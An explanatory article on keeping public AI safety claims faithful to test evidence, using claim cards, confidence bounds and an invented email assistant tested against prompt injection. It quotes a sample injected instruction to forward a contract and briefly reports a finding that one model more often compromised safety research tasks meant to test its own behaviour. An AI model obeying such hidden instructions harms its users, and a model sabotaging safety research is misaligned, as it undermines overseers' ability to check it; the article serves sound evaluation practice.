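# Controlling what a public AI safety or security claim may say

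## How a test result becomes a public claim

AI developers, security firms and research institutes regularly publish findings about the safety and security of AI systems, such as how often a model refuses to help with a crime, how often an attacker can trick it, or whether a safeguard works. Each finding starts as a test record and is rewritten several times before most readers see it in a blog post or news headline. By then, it often overstates what the test showed. Claim control is the work of preventing this. An organisation that practises it records the evidence for each public sentence, decides which numbers may appear first, bans some phrases, and has people review drafts before publication.

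### The vocabulary

In a hypothetical test, a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests from test set X to its model, and the model refuses 970 of them. Eight terms cover most of how such a result becomes a public claim.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A public sentence, figure, chart or badge that tells readers something about a system's safety or security | "The model refuses 97% of harmful requests" |
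| Evidence | The stored test results, method description and system version on which a claim rests | The 1,000 scored answers, the scoring instructions, the model's build number |
| Caveat | A limit that must travel with the claim | "English only, one attempt per request" |
| Headline number | The figure that most readers will take as the main result because it stands in a title, summary, chart or post | "97%" in the title of the launch post |
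| Claim card | A one-page record tying one claim to its evidence, caveats, permitted wording and forbidden wording | A page that permits "refused 970 of 1,000 requests from test set X" |
| Claim registry | The maintained list of all claim cards, with the status and owner of each | A spreadsheet showing that the test lead owns the 97% claim and that it is still current |
| Forbidden wording | Phrases that writers may not use for a given claim, or at all, usually with a replacement | Not "blocks harmful requests" but "refused 97% of the requests in test set X" |
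| Approval queue | The ordered set of drafts waiting for named reviewers, none of which may go out before sign-off | The launch post waits for the test lead, then for a lawyer |

A claim does not have to be a sentence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a publisher that made the same claim, on the same kind of evidence, in six model cards (short public descriptions of a model). Three cards stated the claim in prose, two set a pair of scores side by side, and one put it in a table cell. A rule that covers only sentences would miss half of them. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2010, defines a claim more strictly, as a statement that someone can test for truth and that objective evidence supports. Many public claims about AI would not meet that definition, which is the reason for controlling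 them.

The names are not standard. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026), a work on brain imaging, uses "claim card" to mean a data record holding one finding and its statistics. *When A Beats B Needs Evidence* (2026), a work on quantum software, uses the same term for a tool that breaks "A beats B" into comparisons an auditor can check one at a time. *ResearchLoop* (2026), a design for AI-assisted research, has a "claim ledger" similar to a claim registry, whose main function is to prevent "scope inflation".

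### From results table to headline

A test team's results table might show that model build 3.2 refused 970 of the 1,000 requests in test set X and gave usable help on the other 30. The table might also record that the requests were plainly worded and in English, that each was tried once, and that there was no outer filter on the model's inputs or outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 95.8% to 97.9%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling requests like those in set X.

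Even at this stage, the number depends heavily on who or what did the scoring, so a count such as "970 refusals" is incomplete without the scoring rule. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five public sets of harmful prompts. Each set comes with its own scorer (an AI judge plus its instructions), and they applied every scorer to every set. They generated each answer once and reused it, so that within a prompt set only the scoring changed. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that set's own scorer marked about 97% of the answers unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe, because it counts an answer as a failure only if it contains specific harmful detail.

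The next document is the system card, in which an AI developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Suppose it says the model "refused 97.0% of harmful requests in test set X". The result no longer includes the build number or the interval. The build number matters because companies often test one version and ship another. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, notes that OpenAI's system card for o1 warned that the tested model was near-final and the production model might perform differently. Careful developers include other caveats too. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it had built its safety tests to be difficult, that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and that it ran the tests without system-level safeguards. Someone who sees the score without these caveats may well think the product fails more often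 than it does.

The launch post shortens the claim further, to "our model refuses 97% of harmful requests." This leaves out the test set and the kind of attacker it represented. Set X represented a person who asks once, plainly, and gives up. If a more persistent person tries ten different requests, and each has an independent 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. A skilled attacker would choose requests that are more likely to work.

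Then comes the headline, "New AI model blocks harmful requests", which has no number in it at all. The 30 failures have vanished.

Real results can also be exaggerated as they are repeated, and not always in the developer's favour. In early 2025 Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the model blocked none of them. Fortune (2025) reported that it "failed every single test". Capacity Media went further with the headline *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. The result was bad, and much worse than the 26% attack success rate that the researchers measured for OpenAI's o1. But with a sample of only 50, the true rate for DeepSeek on HarmBench could be as low as about 93%, and "all safety tests" includes tests that nobody had run. Cisco also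 suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened its safeguards, but a count of harmful answers can't establish a cause.

Sometimes a number is changed by mistake between the test and the public claim. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of "coding deception", roughly how often a model misleads its user about programming work. The labels gave GPT-5 50% and the older o3 47.4%, yet o3 had a much taller bar, as Somatirtha reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Launch Hit by Chart Controversy, Altman Apologises*. OpenAI later corrected the GPT-5 figure to 16.5%, which PC Gamer pointed out fits the height of the original bar. Chief executive Sam Altman said people "were working late and were very tired", according to Tech.co. The wrong label made OpenAI's own model look worse, so a wish to promote the model cannot explain the error. Someone comparing the slide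 with the results table would have caught it.

In health research, where exaggeration has been counted, overstated news claims often appear first in the organisation's own press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them. Depending on the kind of statement, 33% to 40% of the releases went beyond the paper. When a release overstated a causal finding, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Exaggerated releases had no clear advantage in getting coverage. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found caveats in only about 15% of releases. News stories were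 far more likely to include a caveat when the release had one, and there was no sign that caveats reduced coverage.

Both studies are correlational. The closest experimental evidence is a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, in which Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) proposed more careful wording for some of 312 press releases and left the claims in the others alone. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the intervention and 52% without, and coverage was 55% in both groups. The gain was small, but most press releases in the comparison group already matched their evidence, which left little room for improvement. AI news may not behave exactly like health news, but the organisation's own release is the obvious place to start because it is the only text in the chain that the organisation controls.

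### Recurring distortions

Most overstatements take one of a few forms, and a reviewer who knows them can look for each in turn.

- Wider scope: the sentence covers more systems, attacks or situations than the test did. "All safety tests" is one example. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, warns policymakers about another: people read a broad ability, one that also needs common sense and adaptability, out of a score on Mathematical Olympiad questions.
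- Dropped caveat: the result survives and its limit does not. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a "Medium" risk label for persuasion. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that the model only "marginally" crossed the line from low risk, and did so in text, while its voice mode stayed low. The label is easier to repeat than the qualification.
- Selected metric: the organisation has several defensible numbers and shows the flattering one. It might quote only the score with safeguards switched on, and readers then credit the model with safety that partly belongs to the filters around it. The choice between a 97% scorer and a 12% scorer offers the same temptation.
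- Implied endorsement: a real certificate or a respected name lends its authority to something it never covered. The security vendor Mobile-ID holds a US government validation for a hardware token and also sells protection against quantum computers. Mobile-ID's *Governed Claims Register*, a public claim registry, attaches a limit to the first claim: the certificate does not imply validation of any quantum-resistant algorithm.
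- Absolute word: "safe", "secure", "blocks", "proof". AGILAB's *Evidence Claims Policy*, from a software project that the Thales group hosts, bans "tamper-proof" and allows "tamper-evident", and that only when a shipped tool actually recomputes the file hashes.

A single phrase can commit several of these at once. "Blocks harmful requests" has wider scope, no caveat and an absolute verb.

### Why safety claims are harder to check than speed claims

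A customer can check a company's claim that its model writes 100 words a second by running the model and timing it. Safety claims are rarely that easy to check. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from public model cards and evaluation reports and found 38.1% of them well supported overall. For safety claims the figure was 26.3%, the lowest of any group.

Developers keep some evidence private for good reason, since publishing their full set of attacks would hand them to attackers. Other evidence stays private because the testing tools are proprietary. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Often the problem is a lack of documentation. Only about 3% of the published AI test scores in a database kept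 by the research coalition EvalEval have complete setup details, according to its *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks measures its resistance only to those attacks. Once the defence is public, attackers adapt their methods to it. In work on hidden malicious instructions, which Samadi discusses, Google DeepMind found that tests without such adaptation can give false confidence.

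A lack of failures may mean little. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) made the general point that one observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. In the invented example, the 30 harmful answers prove that the model can be made to give harmful answers, but the 970 refusals don't support an equally definite conclusion.

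How much a clean result is worth can be calculated, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possibilities: a model produces harm at rate *p*, or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harm at all, the odds in favour of the worse rate shrink by this factor:

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and a harm rate of 1 in 100, the factor is about 0.07. A person who began at even odds should now put the chance of the worse rate at roughly 7%. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77 and the same person ends up at about 44%. Herley's asymmetry therefore needs a qualification, because a test with no recorded failures is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes that people worry about. The formula also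 assumes that every prompt has the same, independent chance of causing harm, which describes ordinary users better than a determined attacker.

### Origins, and how much of the practice is public

US rules for medicine and advertising already put the burden of supporting a claim on the party making it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products work. In 1972, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, held that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a claim before making it.

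*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is the usual starting point for AI. It argued that published ethics principles gave outsiders no way to hold a developer to account, and asked instead for "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Its ten recommendations include third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attacks on one's own system), incident sharing and secure hardware. They cover how to supply or check evidence, but not how a company should word its claim afterwards. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly held in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should prove that the systems perform as claimed. In 2026, when NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing, it described consistent evaluation practices as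 "only beginning to emerge".

Some organisations publish their rules about wording, mostly where less is at stake than in a frontier model launch. Some benchmark bodies publish conditions for quoting their results. AGILAB publishes its banned phrases with replacements, and Mobile-ID publishes its register. The *Claims Register* from the small software firm behind FirstTry lets the firm's writers mention the encryption of the platform FirstTry runs on, but forbids them to present it as FirstTry's own. These documents show what the organisations have committed to, but give much less information about how often a reviewer stops a draft.

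The approval steps inside large AI developers are harder to see. OpenAI has said that evaluation results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer who determines which level of safeguards a model needs. These procedures cover a model's risk level and the conditions of its release, but outsiders cannot learn from them who may remove a sentence from the launch post. Samadi compared eight release documents from four developers and found that the companies kept much of the evidence behind the decisions internal.

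## Filling in a claim card

A writer who hasn't seen the results table should be able to tell from the claim card how much a public sentence may claim. Whoever ran the test should start the card the day the test ends, while they still remember which attacks the team skipped and which settings it changed halfway through.

No standard specifies the fields of a claim card, and the twelve described here are a recommended design. One similar template, in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), has many of the same fields and is written for people who audit a finished document from outside.

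Courier is an invented assistant that reads and answers email. In an attack called prompt injection, someone sends a Courier user an email with hidden instructions, such as "forward the latest contract to this address". The company's security team sends Courier 300 such emails, and no file leaves the mailbox. The marketing department now wants to write "Courier blocks prompt injection".

### The twelve fields

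The card begins with the claim, word for word. Rewording "none of 300 attacks succeeded" as "attacks do not succeed" changes the claim, because the new sentence no longer describes a test. If the claim is a chart or a table cell, the card holds an image of it. A shortened version for social media is a new sentence and needs its own card.

The system field needs more than a product name. It covers the model, the build, the settings and anything else that shapes the answers, such as a filter. These details are easy to get wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that said "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also changed the setting at which Fable 5 was reported to have done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort".

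Settings can change a safety result considerably. In one benchmark, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 14.8% of the time, and 21.7% of the time when the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of that model's system card, highlights the increase. Anthropic noted that its other prompt-injection tests had not reproduced the increase, so the setting may not always matter. But anyone who saw the two rates without the setting would think they contradicted each other.

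A product can also contain more than one model. When Claude Fable 5 refused a test prompt, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer in its place. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted the substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A card for the combined score has to name both models.

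Under "what was measured", the test lead defines the outcome and the attacker. For Courier, the outcome is a private file reaching an outside address, and the attacker is a stranger who can send one email and cannot see how Courier reacts. Without these definitions, a number is hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 99.8% on OpenAI's prompt-injection test, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring, and judged 99.8% far too high for a realistic test. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, but how much that should worry a customer depends on what the attacks were.

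Developers may also use one term for different measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audited how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic published scores for several of the qualities the audit looked for, but defined and measured them differently, which made the companies harder to compare.

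The next field holds the name and version of the test set and the dates of testing. Dates matter because attack methods improve, so a customer may learn little about this year's attackers from last year's clean result. The card should also record any chance that the model saw the test during training. Systems trained on a benchmark's contents, or even its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material, according to *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes.

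The card needs the exact scoring rule, because the scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared disagreed widely about the same answers. For Courier, an attack succeeds if the file arrives in the attacker's mailbox. That rule excludes near misses, in which Courier drafts the forwarding email but doesn't send it, so the team should count those separately. Where an AI model does the scoring, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

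For sample size, the card should give raw counts as well as percentages, since 0 of 300 and 0 of 30 are both 0%. The uncertainty reported beside them depends on what the claim covers. In AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST uses the term "generalized accuracy" for a model's accuracy on the wider population of questions like those in the test. Public claims are nearly always about that wider population, and a team can know a model's score on 200 fixed questions almost exactly and still be unsure how it would do on another 200.

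The card also states who ran the test: the developer's staff, a contractor the developer paid, or an outside body with its own access. Any of them can do careful work, but readers reasonably give more weight to a tester with no commercial interest in the result. A writer who does not know who ran the test may wrongly call it "independent".

Known gaps are the attacks, languages and conditions that the test left out. An empty box here is ambiguous, so Samadi's three labels are useful. An auditor marks an item "not relevant" only if the claim's stated scope excludes it. "Not reported" earns little or no credit, because outsiders cannot credit work they cannot see. "Redacted" can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why. The same labels work inside a company, where readers should always be able to tell "we did not test this" from "we tested it and the lawyers removed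 the result".

A workable rule is to require a caveat beside the claim only when knowing about a gap would change what a reasonable reader does. Courier's customers would want to know that the attackers never adapted their methods, but they don't need to know which operating system the test server ran. If a card requires fifteen caveats, no editor will print them all, and the claim will probably be published with none.

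The last three fields are short. The forbidden wording should include the marketing department's first proposed phrase if the evidence does not support it. The owner is a named person who can answer questions about the claim and withdraw it. The expiry should be a date or an event, whichever comes first, and the most important event is a change to the system.

### Judging whether the evidence supports the sentence

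Someone can fill in all twelve fields accurately even when the test does not support the claim. To catch this, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose three questions in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief based on their paper *Measurement to Meaning*. What exactly is someone claiming? What did they test? What is the evidence that the claim is valid, given that test?

The evidence a claim needs depends on whether it is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy, or a construct, which they cannot, such as intelligence. "No file left the mailbox in this test" is about a criterion, but "Courier is secure" is about a construct, so a count of files cannot settle it without a further argument about what security consists of.

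The brief's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. The brief compares three claims that could be published with the same high score. According to the brief, the score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from questions without answer options. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported.

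To make these judgements, Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity. The brief concentrates on claims about ability, but the authors intend the framework for claims about risk too. Applied to "Courier blocks prompt injection", it gives poor results:

| Kind of validity | Question | Answer for Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | No. Hidden instructions can also arrive in attachments, web pages and calendar invitations |
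| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established, validated standard? | Unknown. The team has not compared its emails with any outside test |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | Only if Courier could have sent the file. If a bug stopped it from forwarding anything, it would also have passed |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Unknown. The test mailbox held 40 messages, and real ones hold thousands |
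| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the result? | Customers may drop other protections because they believe "blocks" |

Based on the construct row, the team adds an easy check. Acting as Courier's legitimate user, they ask it to forward the file 20 times, and it does so every time. Because the forwarding feature works, the zero in the results table is evidence of resistance.

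The framework has no pass mark and describes its own ratings of GPQA as subjective, so two reviewers may disagree about the same card. Their disagreement will at least be about something specific, such as whether attachments matter.

A claim that one product beats another needs a further check, because running the same 300 emails against a rival doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if many of the emails exploit a feature that only the rival has, the ranking will be misleading.

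Government guidance on qualifying claims is still developing, and it fits ability tests better than attack tests. NIST's January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmark testing, AI 800-2, covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. When NIST announced the draft, it noted that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. The draft's introduction, quoted in Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, focuses on measuring capabilities, "although many practices also apply to evaluating other behavioral properties of models". The Princeton comment asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right, arguing that accuracy is necessary but insufficient.

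In its July 2026 guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, the International Network says evaluators should define precisely what they intend to measure before they test, because that definition limits the claims they can make afterwards. They should also acknowledge what the definition excludes. For Courier, this means writing the "what was measured" field before sending the first email. A team that writes it afterwards can fit the definition to whatever came out well. The Network's guidance doesn't cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from November, concerns a different kind of test, which measures how much AI adds to what people can do. A team with 300 failed attacks therefore has to work out most of the qualification for itself.

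### Three hundred attacks and no successes

Suppose every attack email has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound after *n* attempts with no success is roughly 3/*n*. To lower it to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts with no success. The usual two-sided 95% interval for 300 attempts would end at about 1.2%, so the card should specify which one the team used.

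If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail only about one time in twenty. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with rates much above 1%, but not with lower ones. At 0.1%, all 300 would fail about 74% of the time. A popular email service might receive 10,000 such emails in a short time, and about 100 would succeed at a 1% rate, or about ten at 0.1%. So "none of 300" is compatible with files being stolen regularly.

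This calculation depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the attempts are independent. Suppose the team wrote only 30 different emails and sent each ten times. If Courier always reacts to the same email in the same way, the test gives 30 independent results, not 300, and the upper bound rises to about 10%. The card should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of attempts.

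The other assumption is that future attackers resemble the ones in the test. Neither assumption holds for an adaptive attacker, who changes each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. The attempts are no longer independent, and the chance of success can rise as the attacker learns. Such an attacker will also try kinds of email that the security team never thought of. A successful attack can also be reused. Someone who finds a working email on attempt 400 can send it another 9,600 times and may succeed thousands of times, which the 1% bound does not rule out.

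A company that wants to make a claim about adaptive attackers has to hire some, and it should count attackers instead of emails. It might give 20 skilled people a day each to get a file out of Courier. If all 20 failed, the upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in a day would be about 14%. That looks much worse than 1%, but it is much more relevant to a customer with valuable secrets.

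With the calculation done, the team can complete the card:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact sentence | "In our October 2026 test of Courier 4.1, none of 300 emails with hidden instructions got a private file out of the mailbox." |
| System and version | Courier 4.1, build 4127, default settings; spam filter off so that every email reached Courier |
| What was measured | Whether hidden instructions in one incoming email make Courier send a private file to an outside address. The attacker cannot see Courier's reaction |
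| Test set and date | Internal set MAIL-3: 300 different emails in English, none of them in the model's training data; 12–16 October 2026 |
| Scoring method | An attack succeeds if the file arrives in the attacker's mailbox. Automatic check; two staff members also read all 300 logs |
| Sample size and uncertainty | 0 of 300, no missing results; one-sided 95% upper bound about 1%. In 4 attempts Courier drafted the email but did not send it. Courier forwarded the file in 20 of 20 legitimate requests |
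| Who ran the test | The company's own security team; nobody outside has repeated it |
| Known gaps | No adaptive attackers; no attachments, web pages or calendar invitations; no other languages; no mailbox with more than 40 messages |
| Caveats that must appear | The company ran the test; the attackers did not adapt; a success rate of up to about 1% remains possible for emails like these |
| Forbidden wording | "Blocks", "immune", "secure", "0% success rate", "independent" |
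| Owner | Head of security testing |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or the next build if that comes sooner |

The permitted claim with its caveats is: "In our October 2026 test of Courier 4.1, none of 300 emails with hidden instructions got a private file out of the mailbox. The attackers did not adapt to Courier's reactions, and up to about 1% of emails like these could still succeed." The word "our" covers the caveat about who ran the test.

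The card rules out these three sentences:

- "Courier blocks prompt injection." The team tested one route and one goal, and even there the evidence allows for some successes.
- "Fewer than 1 in 100 attackers can steal a file from Courier." The bound applies to single emails, and an attacker can send as many as they like. This sentence is the most dangerous of the three because it contains a real number and sounds cautious.
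- "Courier keeps your confidential email safe." Email can leak in many ways that have nothing to do with hidden instructions, and the test covered none of them.

### What published documents leave out

Outsiders have tried to fill in cards of this kind from what developers publish, and they have had trouble. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, designed a short form that covers all the reported tests of one model, whereas a claim card covers one sentence. It lists the types of input and output and the languages that the developer tested, then each ability or safety feature with its benchmark, metric and score, and the way the tester prompted the model. The authors then tried to complete it for three models. (*Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a separate and much larger project.)

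The card for OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the easiest to fill in because the institute makes a point of openness. Even so, Dhar and colleagues often had to check other papers and benchmark websites to find out which metric a score used. The institute reported safety as a single average, 80.6, over six datasets. Nobody can tell from that average whether the model did well on all six risks or very badly on one of them.

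The card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base was harder to fill in. The developers listed the 119 languages they trained the model on but did not clearly say which ones they tested. A review of the benchmarks identified 66. In the launch material, the developers praised the model's creative writing and role-playing but named no benchmark for either. The safety part of the card stayed empty because they reported no specific safety tests.

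The paper found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, but no metric or prompting method for any of them. On safety, Google's blog post mentioned a review by its internal Responsibility and Safety Committee but gave no findings, test names or procedures. On a claim card, that review would go under "who ran the test", and the evidence fields beside it would be blank.

Three models are too few to show how common each omission is, and the authors do not claim to have done a full survey. All three releases date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest developers now publish much longer safety documents. The Simula analysis of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that greater length does not remove the problem. The Simula team, led by Michael Riegler, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They looked at how open the documents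 were, whether outsiders could check the results, and how the companies presented them, but did not test the models.

Some of Anthropic's headline results depended on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or configurations that the public cannot use. The researchers found similar practices at the other two companies. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons with competitors and about contamination (test material that had leaked into training data), but also found that it had stopped disclosing some contamination details that its earlier cards had included.

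Simula's researchers most sharply criticised the card's emphasis. The card included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. Mythos 5 had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm risks. Anthropic reported all of this, but in Simula's judgement gave it little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and regard the pattern as industry-wide.

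Whether a headline is too reassuring is partly a matter of taste, and a claim card would improve Simula's own summary too. It repeats "seven times more likely" without the two underlying rates, so readers cannot tell whether the behaviour went from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Still, the criticism identifies a failure that complete disclosure does not prevent, because a developer can publish every bad result and still leave them out of the summary. Under the caveat rule, a decline that would change a customer's decision must appear beside the reassuring sentence, and a mention 100 pages later is not enough.

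### Whether anyone will fill them in

One objection to claim cards is that they are paperwork. Researchers have for years proposed forms for documenting AI systems, and Dhar and colleagues concede that many are long, slow to produce and little used. Developers may add that they already test their models internally, and that publishing the results means more work and some embarrassment where performance is uneven.

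A card is easier to fill in if it asks for less. An EvalCard covers only tests that a developer has already run. A claim card can be narrower still, since a company needs one only for a sentence it wants to publish, and it can keep the card private. Software can also fill in some of the card. A 2026 position paper, *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, includes a completed "Fairness Card", generated from a structured data file, for a Qwen model. For Courier, the same approach could fill in the build, settings, test set, dates, scoring rule and counts from the test log. People would still have to write the sentence, the gaps and the caveats, which need judgement.

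The three case studies also suggest that skipping the card saves less work than it seems to. Dhar and colleagues spent hours recovering metrics and prompting methods that the developers presumably knew when they ran the tests. A company that skips the card has to do the same search later, when a journalist or regulator asks where a number came from.

This does not prove that busy companies will use cards. Dhar and colleagues have not tested EvalCards with developers or readers. They also warn of "compliance washing", in which a company discloses something incomplete or flattering and treats its duty as done. Staff can do the same with a claim card by writing "none known" under gaps and adding a caveat that nobody could object to.

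Samadi's scoring method offers a partial defence. An auditor rates a public claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as its scope, its threat model and the safeguards behind it. The category weights add up to 100, so a claim rated 3 in every category scores 75. The auditor separately rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A claim can score 75 and still have a "low" confidence rating because most of the evidence is secret. A reviewer inside a company can also judge the card and the evidence separately, and refuse a sentence whose card is complete but whose evidence is thin.

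## Deciding which numbers may lead

A claim card can hold several accurate numbers, and usually one of them ends up in the title. A useful rule is that a result can be the headline number only if it has a valid score under the test's published scoring procedure, including its definitions of a pass, a failure and a missing result. Further down, the team can still report results that have no valid score, with an explanation.

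The rule is a recommendation. No standards body has adopted it in these words, although some benchmark organisations enforce very similar rules. It applies when a team scores a whole run in its own way, and when a team follows the method but some test items produce no valid score.

The rule restricts rates and grades, not discoveries. If someone uses an improvised attack to get a file out of Courier, the company can lead with that fact, because one confirmed theft needs no scoring method. Without this exception, a company could use the rule to bury bad news.

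### Runs scored some other way

Suppose a public benchmark, Postbox-500, has 500 attack emails. Its rules specify the AI judge that scores the answers, the settings, and one attempt per email. Courier's team might run the free practice version instead, use its own judge, or switch on an extra filter. Any of these changes would produce a number that looks exactly like a Postbox-500 score, and customers will compare it with other products' scores.

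Khan and Hadfield-Menell got a score of 97% with one judge and 12% with another from identical answers, which suggests that changing the judge can affect a score more than changing the product. A practice score may also mislead because the developers may have tuned the product to the practice emails.

A team may not know that its set-up differs from everyone else's. In late 2025, CAISI, the NIST centre that tests advanced AI models, realised that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation and learned of the difference from transcripts (full logs of a model's actions) that the others had posted. When a published method leaves a setting unclear, nobody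 can say which score is official, so each team should state its setting beside its score.

The usual remedy is to rerun the test properly. Until then, the practice score can appear in the body of a report if the same sentence explains what it is: "On the practice version of Postbox-500, which we also used during development, Courier resisted 96% of attacks."

### Items with no valid score

The team now runs the official version with the right judge and settings. Courier resists 418 of the 500 attacks and fails against 22. The other 60 have no valid score. In 41 of them Courier froze before it finished reading the email, and in 19 the judge returned no verdict.

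Similar problems occur in real tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. If a model refuses a task, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done it.

Courier's score depends on what the team does with the 60:

| Treatment of the 60 items | Calculation | Score |
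|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 418 / 440 | 95.0% |
| Count them as failures | 418 / 500 | 83.6% |
| Count them as passes | 478 / 500 | 95.6% |

If all 500 items had produced a score, the result would have been between 83.6% and 95.6%. The 95.0% figure is near the top of that range because dropping the 60 items amounts to assuming that Courier would have resisted 57 of them, the same proportion as in the rest. That assumption would be reasonable if the judge's server had failed at random, but a bad one if long, complicated emails make Courier freeze and are also better at fooling it. This 12-point range comes on top of sampling uncertainty, and a larger test would not narrow it if the same share of items went missing.

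How the team treats missing items can also decide which product wins. Suppose a rival resists 440 attacks and fails against 60, with no missing items, for a score of 88.0%. Courier beats it if the team drops Courier's missing items and loses if the team counts them as failures, so a team that chooses the treatment after seeing both results is also choosing the winner.

Someone could choose badly without being dishonest, because there is a reasonable argument for each way of counting the items where Courier froze. Perhaps they are passes, because no file left the mailbox. Perhaps they are failures, because the customer's email went unread and the same attack might work on the next attempt. Or perhaps they should be excluded because the test was inconclusive. People who have spent a year building Courier will probably be most convinced by the argument that makes it look best.

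The method therefore has to settle the question before the run. One workable rule is to repair faults in the testing and count the product's own faults as failures. Staff would read the 19 emails that the judge failed to score and count the 41 freezes as failures. If they found that Courier had resisted 17 of the 19, its score would be 435 of 500, or 87.0%. The method should also set a limit on missing items, such as 5%, above which a run has no headline score.

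In a test of dangerous abilities, counting missing items as failures can make the model look safer than it may be, because a "pass" may mean that the model managed to do something harmful. The published method should specify which outcome is worse and count missing items as that outcome.

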